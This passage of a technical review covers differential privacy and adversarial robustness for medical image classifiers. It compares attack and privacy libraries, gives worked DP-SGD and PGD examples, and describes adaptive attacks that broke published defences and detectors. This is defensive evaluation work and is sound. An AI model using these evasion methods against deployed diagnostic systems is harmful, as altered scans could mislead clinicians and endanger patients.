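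CleverHans contains reference implementations of attacks, including FGSM and PGD. Research groups that use the same version and settings run the same attack, so they can compare their results. The library also has a folder for defences, but the catalogue entry *CleverHans* describes it as unfinished.

### Versions and maintenance

Neither library is in active development as of late 2026. The table compares them with three alternatives: Opacus, which trains private models in PyTorch, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and Foolbox, which both supply attacks.

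| Library | Newest release | Frameworks | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Privacy | 0.9.0 (February 2024) | TensorFlow | No release for nearly three years |
| CleverHans | 4.0.0 | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, JAX | No code changes in the latest year counted |
| Opacus | 1.6.0 (May 2026) | PyTorch | Active |
| ART | 1.20.1 | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, scikit-learn and others | No newer release as of June 2026 |
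| Foolbox | 3 | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | No code changes in the latest year counted |

TensorFlow Privacy may not run on a current installation of TensorFlow. DepScope's *tensorflow-privacy* lists tensorflow-estimator as a requirement, but TensorFlow dropped its estimator code after version 2.15, according to a reply in the forum thread *Need help finding WideDeepModel*. In *Cant install tensorflow-privacy on colab {urgent}*, one user reported that importing the library failed inside tensorflow-estimator. Installing TensorFlow 2.15 or earlier is the safest course.

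Google's newer work on private training goes into another library, JAX-Privacy. Balle and McKenna (2025) announced version 1.0 in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* and promised continued development. Opacus is the natural choice for PyTorch users. Its May 2026 release added support for mixed-precision training and for splitting large models across several processors (Opacus, *Releases*).

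CleverHans's list of tested software includes Python 3.6, PyTorch 1.7 and TensorFlow 2.4, according to Ecosyste.ms, a tracker of open-source projects. These versions date from 2020 or earlier, so a developer may have to build an old software environment to run the library. Its results are still valid where it runs, because PGD has not changed since then.

releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a critical vulnerability, rated 9.8 out of 10, in ART versions up to 1.20.1. One component loads model files without preventing them from creating arbitrary Python objects, so a malicious file could run code on the tester's computer. A hospital should not use that component to test models from untrusted sources.

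It is unclear how often medical studies use these tools. Download counts cover every field and include automatic installations. DepScope lists 3,699 weekly downloads for TensorFlow Privacy, and Ecosyste.ms lists 1,707 monthly downloads for CleverHans and 4,305 for Foolbox.

### What each library trains, attacks, defends and certifies

| Library | Trains | Attacks | Defends against altered inputs | Certifies |
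|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Privacy | Private models | Membership inference, in a separate package | No | Calculates ε |
| Opacus | Private models | No | No | Calculates ε |
| CleverHans | No | Evasion | Unfinished | No |
| Foolbox | No | Evasion | No | No |
| ART | Adversarially trained models | Evasion, poisoning, model extraction, inference about training data | Preprocessing, adversarial training, detection | Some models, against evasion |
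| AutoAttack | No | Evasion | No | No |

Model extraction means copying a model by querying it. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) documentation covers the widest range of tasks, and ART is the only library discussed here that supplies both attacks and a full set of defences.

AutoAttack is a fixed test rather than a toolkit, and runs four attacks in turn: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a search for the smallest successful change, and a black-box attack that uses only the model's outputs. The user sets little beyond the distance and the budget, so it is hard to run a weak test by accident. However, the standard version includes a loss function that compares the scores of four classes, so a developer has to modify the test for a classifier with only two or three diagnoses.

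### Training a chest X-ray classifier with TensorFlow Privacy

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest X-rays, with at most three from any patient. It chooses these settings:

- **Clipping norm:** 1. TensorFlow's guide recommends the median or a higher percentile of the gradient lengths, and notes that 1 often works well.
- **Noise multiplier:** 2.
- **Batch size and passes:** 64 images and five passes, or about 781 steps.
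- **Microbatches:** 32 per batch, each with two images. The optimiser clips the average gradient of each microbatch, which is faster than clipping every image's gradient.
- **δ:** one in a million, well below one divided by the number of images.

The standard deviation of the noise in each entry of the average gradient is the noise multiplier times the clipping norm, divided by the number of microbatches. Here it is 2 × 1/32, or about 0.06. The guide reports that values of 0.01 or lower have generally worked, so this model may learn poorly. Reaching 0.01 with the same noise multiplier would take 200 microbatches and therefore a larger batch, which would raise ε.

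The accounting function returns a short written report. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, in *How Private are DP-SGD implementations?*, reproduce one for the same dataset size, batch size, noise, passes and δ, also with microbatching. It gives two values of ε for each image:

| Assumption about the batches | ε |
|---|---|
| Each image occurs once per pass | 12.595 |
| Poisson sampling | 1.199 |

Poisson sampling draws each image independently, as in the standard form of DP-SGD. If the hospital's software samples this way, ε is 1.2, and an attacker with a 1% false positive rate can identify at most 3.3% of the training images. If the software instead shuffles the images and works through them, the hospital should report an ε of 12.6, which does not usefully limit the share an attacker could identify at that false positive rate.

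Microbatches of two images are a poor choice here. Grouping images doubles the influence one image can have under the usual definition of privacy, according to TensorFlow's *tf_privacy.compute_dp_sgd_privacy_statement*. Clipping each image separately would halve the noise in the average gradient and lower the more cautious ε from 12.6 to about 5.6, but it would slow training.

None of these figures covers all of a patient's images together. The function can also calculate a patient-level guarantee if the developer enters the maximum number of images per patient, but only with Rényi accounting. The report above used a tighter method, for which the library offers no patient-level figure. Under the simple rule of multiplying ε by the number of images per patient, three images would raise ε from 1.2 to 3.6.

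The developer should take ε from the function's output, not from an example. In TensorFlow's tutorial, which trains a model on handwritten digits, the function prints an ε of 0.563, but the sentence below the output gives 1.18.

The membership inference tests can partly check the privacy guarantee. Ignoring δ, any attack's true positive rate minus its false positive rate cannot exceed (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.54 for an ε of 1.2. A measured difference of 0.05 is compatible with the guarantee but does not prove it, because a better attack might produce a larger difference. A difference clearly above 0.54 would mean there was an error in the training or accounting. Knolle and colleagues also found that a low average can hide highly exposed patients.

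Private training also takes longer than ordinary training. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *JAX-Privacy*, timed image networks of about 10 million parameters on one consumer graphics card. Private training ran at about half the ordinary speed with JAX-Privacy and about a tenth with Opacus. McKenna and colleagues develop JAX-Privacy. They used both libraries' default settings, so Opacus might run faster if tuned. They give no measurements for TensorFlow Privacy but describe its slowdown as historically much larger than JAX-Privacy's. TensorFlow Privacy gained a faster way to clip gradients in 2023, but according to Ecosyste.ms, at launch this worked only for networks made of dense and embedding layers, and most X-ray classifiers use convolutional layers.

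### Attacking the classifier with CleverHans

To test the finished classifier with PGD, the hospital chooses these settings:

- **Distance:** ℓ∞.
- **Budget:** 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. This equals the limit that Bortsova and colleagues used.
- **Steps:** 40, each of 0.001. Together they could cover four times the budget, so the attack has room to change direction.
- **Restarts:** five. PGD can get stuck, so the developer runs it from five random starting points within the budget.

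CleverHans returns altered images, and the developer runs the classifier on them and counts the correct answers. Suppose the classifier gets 900 of 1,000 unaltered X-rays right, and the developer then runs PGD on the X-rays five times. The classifier gets 310 right after the first run, but only 270 right in all five runs. Robust accuracy is then 27%, because an attacker needs only one success per image. Averaging the five runs would overstate it.

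The 27% is an upper limit on the model's accuracy under attacks of this size, since a stronger attack could only lower it. The developer should repeat the test at several budgets. At a budget of zero, the result must match ordinary accuracy. At 0.5, the attacker can turn every X-ray into the same uniform grey, so accuracy should fall at least as low as guessing. If it stays higher, the attack is failing for technical reasons, such as gradient masking.

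Other libraries make this check easier. The sample code in Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native* gives a single PGD attack eight budgets, ranging from 0 to 1. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.5.0*, ART's SecurityCurve tool runs PGD to plot accuracy against the budget and checks for signs of gradient masking.

According to CleverHans's instructions, researchers should report the library version, the attack and all its settings. The sample report in those instructions, however, gives accuracy only under FGSM, an attack too weak to support a claim of robustness.

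### Mistakes in private training

McKenna and colleagues warn that faulty private training often looks like a success. A bug that leaves out some of the noise makes the model learn better, so you can't detect it from the accuracy curve.

The most common mistake is to shuffle the images but calculate ε for Poisson sampling. Shuffling is convenient because it produces equal-sized batches and does not require random access to a large dataset. But it uses every image exactly once per pass, whereas Poisson sampling leaves an attacker unsure whether an image was used at all.

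Chua and colleagues (2024) calculated how much this matters for one pass of 10,000 steps, with δ at one in a million:

| Noise multiplier | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 1.96 | Above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | Below 0.031 | Above 0.26 |

With a noise multiplier of 0.5, shuffling was almost no better than reading the images in a fixed order, which gives an ε of about 11.00. The researchers proved this with an extreme case in which the target's gradient points one way and everyone else's points the other. With little noise, the batch containing the target stands out. This result undermines a footnote in TensorFlow Privacy's report suggesting that the true ε for shuffled data is probably closer to the Poisson figure. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, also found substantial gaps between shuffling and Poisson sampling over several passes through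 the data.

Real training runs can also leak more than the ε calculated for Poisson sampling allows. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) trained models many times with and without a target record and had an attacker guess which models had been trained on it. If the attacker's false positive rate is α and the false negative rate is β, the true ε is at least ln((1 − β − δ)/α). For example, if the attacker detects the record 32% of the time with 1% false alarms, ε is at least about 3.5.

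For a small network trained on pictures of clothing with a nominal ε of 1, the audit found that the actual ε was at least 3.46 with batches of 100 and at least 0.96 with batches of 1,000. The attacker in these tests could insert some specially made gradients, which real attackers can rarely do. The discrepancy was worse when the software shuffled incorrectly, forming the batches first and then shuffling only their order. The actual ε was then at least 1 when the nominal value was 0.1.

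A developer can avoid the problem by using software that samples data the way the privacy accounting assumes. Opacus converts the developer's data loader into a private version, with Poisson sampling as an option. JAX-Privacy also provides Poisson samplers.

Another mistake is to use layers that mix examples. Batch normalisation, which many X-ray networks contain (including DenseNet-121), adjusts each image's values using the average for the batch. Suppose three patients have values of 1, 2 and 3 in such a layer. Subtracting the average of 2 gives the first patient −1. If the third patient's value were 9, the average would be 4 and the first patient would get −3. The third patient's X-ray therefore affects the first patient's gradient, so clipping each gradient separately no longer limits one patient's influence on the model. Developers usually switch to group normalisation, which uses only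 the values within one image. Opacus can warn about incompatible layers before training starts, according to Analytics India Magazine.

### Mistakes in attack tests

A budget can be interpreted only alongside its pixel scale. Many networks expect standardised images, which software produces by subtracting an average from each pixel and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If a developer applies a budget of 0.01 after this step, the largest change to the original X-ray is only 0.00225, or little more than half a brightness level out of 255, so almost any model would look robust. Conversely, a developer who copies Bortsova and colleagues' budget of 0.02 from its original scale of −1 to 1 into a test on a scale from 0 to 1 doubles the size of the attack. Foolbox reduces the risk of such mistakes by having the developer specify the lowest and highest pixel values when loading the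 model.

Testing only with FGSM can make a vulnerable model look robust, and even PGD missed weaknesses in some of the privately trained models that Boenisch and colleagues tested. Developers should therefore use PGD with restarts and at least one attack that needs no gradients.

CleverHans attacks whatever function the developer supplies. If a system cleans each image x with a filter T before passing it to the classifier f, the developer should supply the whole pipeline, f(T(x)). If the developer supplies only f, CleverHans produces images that fool f, and cleaning them afterwards measures only how well the filter removes an attack designed for a system without it.

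Even a PGD attack that includes T can mislead if T rounds pixel values. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient through T is zero almost everywhere. PGD may then leave the image unchanged, and the developer will measure high robust accuracy even though a different attack could defeat the pipeline.

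## Do the defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Most of the defences do not hold against an attacker who knows them. Attacks designed for a particular defence have usually removed much or all of the protection its developers measured, and researchers have shown this for five defences for medical images. Adversarial training has held up better than most cleaning and detection methods. Mathematical guarantees, such as those of randomised smoothing and differential privacy, hold regardless of the attack.

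### Why ready-made attacks overstate protection

Many studies create attacked images against the undefended model and then run the same images through the defence. The perturbations are tailored to that model, so the defence only has to disrupt them. An attacker who knew about the defence would look for a perturbation that still works against it.

Suppose a model reads a row of four pixels and computes the score 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − x₄, where a higher score means disease. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.05, the best attack darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the other two, which lowers the score by 0.40. The developer then adds a filter that replaces the first two pixels with their average and does the same for the last two. The darkening and brightening now cancel out, so the same attack no longer changes the score and the filter appears to give complete protection.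 But an attacker who knows about the filter can darken all four pixels. Both averages then fall by 0.05 and the score falls by 0.20, which is half the drop without the filter.

For a linear model with a linear filter, the ready-made attack never does more damage than the adapted one. If vᵢ is the weight of pixel i with the filter included, and sᵢ is the direction (+1 or −1) in which the ready-made attack, designed for the undefended model, changes that pixel, then the ready-made attack moves the score by the budget times Σsᵢvᵢ. The adapted attack moves it by the budget times Σ|vᵢ|, which is at least as large. In the example, the sums are 0 and 4.

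An adaptive evaluation attacks the whole system, including the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, say that the attacker should design the attack after the developer has finalised every detail of the defence. If the developer then changes the defence, the test has to start again.

### Gradient masking

An attack can also fail because of gradient masking, in which the gradient gives no useful direction although damaging perturbations exist within the budget. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients" when the defence's design causes it, and they describe three causes. Rounding leaves no usable gradient, randomness changes the gradient on every run, and long chains of computation can shrink it to almost nothing or make it enormous. Bit-depth reduction uses rounding, random resizing uses randomness, and diffusion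 purification uses a long chain of computation.

Besides accuracy that stays high at very large budgets, they list three other warning signs, which may not catch every case:

- A single-step attack does more damage than a repeated one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
- Random changes within the budget produce wrong answers where the gradient-based attack finds none.

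### Broken defences from 2017 to 2020

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting attacked images. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even against attacks not designed to evade them. Against attacks designed to evade each detector, five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

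One of the ten defences blurred each image with a 3 by 3 average. The blur corrected 80% of the attacked handwritten digits that the model had misread by a narrow margin, when the attacker ignored the blur. But when Carlini and Wagner treated it as an extra layer of the network, they could fool the system with changes no larger than they had needed without it.

Monte Carlo dropout did best. The researchers' first attack designed for the dropout detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They evaded it only after they chose a better loss function. An adaptive test can easily mislead, because they would have reported that the defence worked if they had stopped after the first attack.

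Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. The table shows three defences that resemble the cleaning methods used on medical images. Each row uses a different test, so the rows cannot be compared.

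| Defence | Accuracy in the developers' attack test | Accuracy under an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five input transformations, including JPEG and bit-depth reduction | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which rebuilds images with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

The developers of random resizing had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. It kept 47% accuracy on small photographs, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its developers' claims.

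Researchers responded by testing their defences adaptively. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still defeated all thirteen of the recent defences they chose, although they did not reduce every one to zero accuracy. Many developers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without redesigning it for their own. In one case, the developers' version of PGD omitted the step that takes the sign of the gradient, which made the attack much weaker.

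One of the thirteen defences is especially relevant to medicine because it works like the detector that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tested on medical images, flagging an image if added noise shifts the model's output too much. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacked photographs. Tramèr and colleagues altered photographs so that the model's outputs matched those for an ordinary photograph of another class, and detection fell to 17%. When they also made the attack resistant to noise, it fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the altered photographs. The medical detector may be just as vulnerable to an informed attacker, though nobody appears to have tested this.

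Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand. AutoAttack, one such tool, had covered four of the defences they studied, and it only partly succeeded against two that their own attacks broke completely. They also point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. A defence that resists a fixed list of attacks therefore gives little evidence that it would resist others.

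### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments show the same pattern in newer systems. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested world models, networks a robot uses to predict how its surroundings will change. They attacked the camera images of four such systems and tested JPEG compression, a median filter and random noise as preprocessing defences on eight simulated tasks. They scored each defence by the share of lost performance it recovered, from 0 for no benefit to 1 for full recovery.

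JPEG compression and median filtering recovered the most performance when the attacker ignored them, but they lost more of their benefit than random noise did when the attacker accounted for them. Random noise lost less because it had helped little, and it sometimes made performance worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that engineers should treat such filters as partial protection.

The benefit also depended on the task. Filtering helped most when a robot had to slide a plate, because the plate, table and goal remained recognisable after smoothing. It helped least when the system had to balance a thin pole. The researchers suggest that smoothing blurred the pole along with the attack. Filters have the same problem with small lesions.

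A filter can still give some protection against an attacker who knows about it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that read web pages as images and act on them, cites an earlier experiment in which JPEG compression lowered an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%. The rate rose to 53.3% when the attacker allowed for the compression.

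Their own experiments show that an attacker can do better without knowing the exact settings. They asked a model questions about text in photographs, after attacking the photographs and compressing them with JPEG at quality 20. The model's accuracy was 70.6% when the attack covered qualities from 60 to 95, and fell to 58.5% when the researchers added an attack that also covered lower qualities. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks built against one diffusion purifier also work against others of the same family. Hiding which purifier a hospital uses may therefore give little protection.

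Diffusion purification is also hard to test well. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) attributes this to randomness and to the memory needed to calculate a gradient through many denoising steps. A tester who runs out of memory may use an approximate gradient, which weakens the attack. That helps explain why estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy fell so far as the tests improved. *Keep It Real* (2025), which applies adaptive attacks to compression-based cleaning, likewise concludes from the field's history that developers who skip strong, tailored attacks often overstate robustness.

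### Five medical defences under adaptive attack

In the main adaptive study of medical defences, Levy and colleagues conclude that an informed attacker can evade all five defences. They posted the study as a preprint in January 2022 and then published it as a workshop article, *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2024), where they call the work qualitative. Levy, Amit and Mirsky (2026) extended it under the same title, adding measures for the healthcare community and a discussion of large language models. The conclusion is the same in all three versions.

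The researchers chose defences that had appeared at well-regarded conferences:

- MGM, a detector, records the outputs of the network's last hidden layer for clean images, fits one bell-shaped distribution to them, and flags any image that falls far outside it.
- GMM works similarly but fits a separate distribution for each diagnosis. It also trains the network on attacked images.
- The ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which also train on attacked images.
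- The embedded denoiser builds a denoising autoencoder into the diagnostic network and trains the two together.
- The radial-basis network adds layers whose units respond to how close a signal lies to a learned centre, which should make the output less linear.

They tested these on more than 100,000 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions (and also labelled simply as showing any condition or none), 30,000 X-rays with and without pneumonia, CT images of lung nodules, brain MRI scans from 110 patients, 84,495 retinal scans and skin lesion photographs. For each defence, they first reproduced the original attack and then designed their own, keeping the perturbation within the original size limit.

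The table gives accuracy for the first six rows and Dice for the last two. The GMM figures combine classifier and detector performance.

| Defence and images | No attack | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, with defence | Adaptive attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM, chest X-rays | 95.2% | 0% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Ensemble, lung nodules | 84.7% | 0% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Denoiser, pneumonia X-rays | 85.5% | 30.1% | 43.2% | 3% |
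| Radial-basis, chest X-rays | 84.6% | 62.3% | 50% | 22.9% |
| GMM, pneumonia X-rays | 79.5% | 0% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| GMM, retinal scans | 99% | 0% | 52.1% | 14.1% |
| Radial-basis, brain MRI | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Radial-basis, skin lesions | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.22 |

MGM and the ensemble performed almost perfectly against the original attacks but were almost useless against the adaptive ones. MGM's exact formula made the search for a perturbation unstable, but the researchers used a simpler version of it to build images that passed the real detector. They defeated the ensemble with a single-step attack, which they built by studying each network separately and combining the results.

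GMM and the radial-basis network lost less accuracy, which Levy and colleagues attribute to gradients that were harder to compute. This may be gradient masking rather than real robustness, in which case a better attack would lower accuracy further. Still, GMM kept 14% to 19% accuracy where the undefended network had none, so the preprint's statement that these defences "provide no security" is too strong for GMM.

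The new attacks took the defence into account, but they were also often stronger in general. Against the radial-basis network, for example, the researchers used many small steps, tried several kinds of attack and kept the best result for each image. They did not run these stronger attacks on undefended networks, so the last two columns cannot show how much of each fall came from knowing the defence. On brain MRI, the defended network scored lower under the adaptive attack than the undefended one did under the original attack. The skin lesion result is odd too, because the defended network scored higher under the original attack than the baseline did without any attack.

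In two of the tests, the researchers replaced the published network with a standard one of similar size. The ensemble's original design and the radial-basis network had both performed poorly on the available images, and the researchers could not obtain the radial-basis network's code. These results are therefore stronger evidence against the ideas behind the defences than against the exact systems their developers tested.

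The denoiser result is the most informative about whether secrecy helps. The denoiser's developers had claimed protection only against attackers with limited knowledge, so Levy and colleagues did not use the target's parameters. They trained several surrogate networks with the same defence, attacked those, and tried the most effective images on the target, whose accuracy fell to 3%. However, limited knowledge here still includes knowing which data the target was trained on. Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks transfer less well when the surrogate is trained on different patients, so a real outsider might do worse.

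### Hardened systems and signed images

Levy and colleagues recommend keeping attackers away from the images instead of making the model resist them. Unlike a spam filter or a self-driving car, a hospital's imaging network handles images that the hospital itself produces and stores. Administrators can encrypt the network's traffic, install security updates and restrict access, which closes most of the routes an attacker could use to alter a scan.

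They also recommend digital signatures, which work in three steps:

1. The scanner calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes.
2. It encrypts the hash with a private key that only the scanner holds, and stores the result in the file as the signature.
3. Before reading the image, the diagnostic software calculates the hash again, decrypts the signature with the scanner's public key, and checks that the two match.

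DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already has a field for digital signatures, and some scanners can create them. Changing one pixel by one brightness level or painting in a tumour invalidates the signature, so it protects against changes that the other defences cannot handle. An untouched file passes the check however unusual the patient's anatomy is, so signatures avoid most of the false alarms that make statistical detectors impractical when attacks are rare.

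A signature proves only that a file has not changed since the scanner signed it, so an insider who controls the scanner or its key can sign a false image. Resizing, compressing or cleaning an image breaks its signature, so the software must check the signature first. Photographs from patients' phones and scans from hospitals that do not sign their files would still be unprotected. Levy and colleagues did not test signatures in a working hospital. Neither signatures nor hardening would stop someone from querying a model to learn about its training data.

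### The case for non-adaptive tests

A real attacker may not know that a hospital has added a defence. Dietrich and McShannon justify their non-adaptive thyroid tests on this ground, and add that such tests are standard in research on black-box defences. Athalye and colleagues accept that developers may keep some details of a defence secret, and note that one of the image transformations they broke may be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about it. But they think any convincing threat model should assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

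The thyroid study's own threat model weakens its argument. Under that threat model, the attacker can query the diagnostic model, for example through an online service or a clinical device. If the hospital had already installed a filter, every query would pass through it, so the attacker's search would favour perturbations that survived the filter, even if the attacker had never heard of it. The non-adaptive test fits only an attacker who finished searching before the hospital added the filter, or who searched on an unprotected copy of the product.

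An attacker who knows only part of a defence can also defeat it. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the dropout detector on different data and made images to fool the copy. On handwritten digits, 90% of these images also fooled the original, and 98% did when they allowed changes about 15% larger. Only a few filters are common, so an attacker could also prepare for several at once, as the JPEG experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests.

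A non-adaptive test can show that a defence reduces the damage from particular attacks, at a particular budget, by someone who neither knows about the defence nor queries the protected system. Many real attackers might fit that description. If a defence fails even against an attacker who is unaware of it, it will also fail against one who has studied it. The thyroid study's finding that no filter significantly helped against the frequency attack therefore stands without an adaptive test. An adaptive attack might, however, undo the partial recovery from the speckle attack.

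A non-adaptive test cannot show that a model is robust and is a poor basis for choosing between defences. In the world-model tests, the filters that looked best against an uninformed attacker also lost the most against an informed one. Tramèr and colleagues would keep non-adaptive results in an appendix, as a check that simple attacks fail. Even a good adaptive test gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

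### Guarantees that do not depend on the attack

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect what an attacker learns from the model. The limit holds for every method of extracting information from the model, including methods nobody has invented yet, even if the attacker knows how the training works. A hospital can therefore publish every detail of its private training except the random numbers it drew.

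Attack tests can expose mistakes in private training, but its privacy guarantee does not depend on them. For a filter or a detector, failed attacks are the only evidence of protection. Randomised smoothing is the exception among defences against altered images because it provides a certified radius.

The advantage disappears when the privacy budget ε is as large as the 10⁹ that Ziller and colleagues tested, because the case for using it rests on the attacks they tried. A developer who relies on such a large budget therefore needs adaptive tests, just as one who relies on a filter does.

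## Do reviews compare the defences in controlled experiments?

Reviews rarely compare the defences in controlled experiments, which would keep the model, data, attacks and budgets the same and change only the defence. None of the main reviews tests input cleaning, uncertainty estimation and private training together. The two reviews with detailed benchmarks test only adversarial training, and their results for one small network conflict.

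### What the main reviews cover

A review can compare defences by rerunning them under the same conditions or by statistically combining published results. Combining results makes sense only if the original studies measured the same thing in similar tests. None of the reviews in the table below combines results statistically.

Apostolidis and Papakostas reviewed the field in 2021 in *A Survey on Adversarial Deep Learning Robustness in Medical Image Analysis*. Dong and colleagues later criticised many earlier surveys for covering only one medical task, such as COVID-19 diagnosis, and others for lacking a detailed classification or thorough evaluation of the methods.

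Two later reviews included their own experiments. Muoka and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review and Analysis of Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Adversarial Attack*, ran tests on classification and segmentation. Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, combined a survey with a benchmark on skin lesions. The table compares these reviews with the one by Javed and colleagues and the scoping review of private training by Mohammadi and colleagues.

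| Review | Search method | Defences covered | How it compares them | Attacks considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muoka and colleagues | No section on it | Preprocessing, feature enhancement, adversarial training | Own experiments on classification and segmentation | White-box and black-box |
| Dong and colleagues | No section on it | The same three, plus detection and distillation | Reruns adversarial training only | White-box, query and transfer |
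| Javed and colleagues | No section on it | The widest range, including privacy tools | Ratings in words | Evasion and privacy |
| Neethunath and colleagues | No section on it | Mainly detection and adversarial training | Reruns one kind of adversarial training | White-box, plus one query attack |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Scoping review of 74 studies | Private training | Lists published results | Privacy |

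Feature enhancement changes a network's internal design to make its features harder to disturb. Distillation trains a network to imitate another, more robust one.

Without a stated search method, a reader cannot tell whether a review left out studies in which a defence failed. Even a complete list may lack the details needed to compare defences. Dong and colleagues list about 70 medical defence studies with the year, task, type of defence, attacks and type of image for each, but not the attack budgets, the results or whether the attacks took the defence into account.

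### A broad review that rates defences in words

The review by Javed and colleagues is the broadest of the five. It gives its literature coverage as 381, the highest figure in its own comparison with earlier reviews. It discusses ten kinds of robustness, including resistance to attacks, tolerance of noisy images, performance at unfamiliar hospitals, and recovery from system failures. It also covers both evasion and privacy attacks, as well as bias, uncertainty and changes in patient populations. A developer who knows only one of these areas could use it to find the terms and papers for the others.

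But this breadth makes the evidence harder to use. A table of robustness techniques in "medical diagnostic systems" includes a study of electrical power grids and another that used Yelp reviews. It describes results in phrases such as "reduced memory footprint" and "increased resilience to noise", without giving the size of the change.

Javed and colleagues also rate ten defences on effectiveness, computing cost, ability to handle large datasets and practical use. Five of the ten show how the ratings work:

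| Defence | Effectiveness, in summary | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with several kinds of perturbation | High against varied attacks | High |
| Randomised smoothing | Certified, with a probabilistic guarantee | Low |
| Defensive distillation | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Feature squeezing | Limits the attacker's options | Low |
| PixelDefend | Effective against specific attacks | High |

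The ratings come without accuracy figures, datasets or budgets, so a reader cannot tell how much better "high" is than "moderate". They can also leave out failures. PixelDefend is accurately described as effective against specific attacks, but it lost most of its protection under the attack that Athalye and colleagues designed for it.

The review rates randomised smoothing as needing little computation, but later warns that the computation can be "prohibitive" in some applications. Both can be right, because voting with a few noisy copies is quick while certifying the answer is slow. The rating would be more useful if the review stated which of these tasks it covers.

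The ten defences include cleaning methods and smoothing but not uncertainty estimation or differential privacy, both of which the review discusses elsewhere. They therefore cannot support even a qualitative comparison of the three approaches.

### Contradictions in the software tables

Javed and colleagues compare 16 software packages by ticking the kinds of attack that each one addresses. They tick evasion for TensorFlow Privacy but not for CleverHans, whose main purpose is to generate evasion attacks. The ticks are wrong whether they mark software that produces attacks, which would include CleverHans, or software that defends against them, which would exclude TensorFlow Privacy. In their next table, they write that TensorFlow Privacy is "not explicitly designed for adversarial attacks" and is meant to prevent data leakage. A hospital that used the ticks to choose software for an evasion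 test would pick the wrong package.

Several other entries appear to have moved down a row. The main feature listed for OpenDP, a differential privacy library, is explaining models' decisions, which is the purpose of the package above it. Microsoft SEAL, which performs calculations on encrypted data, is listed with DeepArmor's feature, malware detection. SEAL's own feature appears beside Seldon Alibi, which explains models' predictions.

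The review also treats the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and the "IBM Adversarial Robustness Toolbox" as separate packages and says the second has additional features, but it cites the same 2018 paper for both. It dates CleverHans to 2016 but reports that Goodfellow and colleagues used it in a 2015 paper.

Javed and colleagues say that version 3 of CleverHans certifies robustness, but the current version does not. Their software table lists adversarial training and robustness evaluation among version 3's features, but not certification. The study they describe at greatest length in that section, by Asha and Vinod, compares how well attacks from CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox succeed. It used everyday images and a different dataset for each network, so it provides little evidence about certification or about defences for medical images.

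Many of the review's summaries of individual papers are still useful, but because of these mistakes, readers should check the entries in its tables against the original sources before choosing a defence or a tool.

### A benchmark of adversarial training

Dong and colleagues built their benchmark because defence studies used such different settings that their results were hard to compare. They limited it to adversarial training, which they consider the most effective defence. They reviewed preprocessing, including its risk to small diagnostic features, but did not test it.

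For their main classification tests, they used 1,200 photographs of the retina and 2,750 of skin lesions. They trained networks with five methods:

- **PGD-AT** is standard adversarial training with PGD.
- **TRADES** also penalises differences between the model's answers on clean and attacked images.
- **MART** gives extra weight to examples that the model misclassifies.
- **MPAdvT** uses several kinds of perturbation and was designed for diagnostic models.
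- **HAT** tries to preserve more accuracy on unaltered images.

The table gives accuracy on four grades of diabetic retinopathy under AutoAttack, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. All three networks scored zero without adversarial training.

| Training method | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | Wide-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 28.3% | 24.2% | 41.5% |
| TRADES | 12.5% | 25.0% | 42.8% |
| MART | 36.7% | 26.8% | 40.3% |
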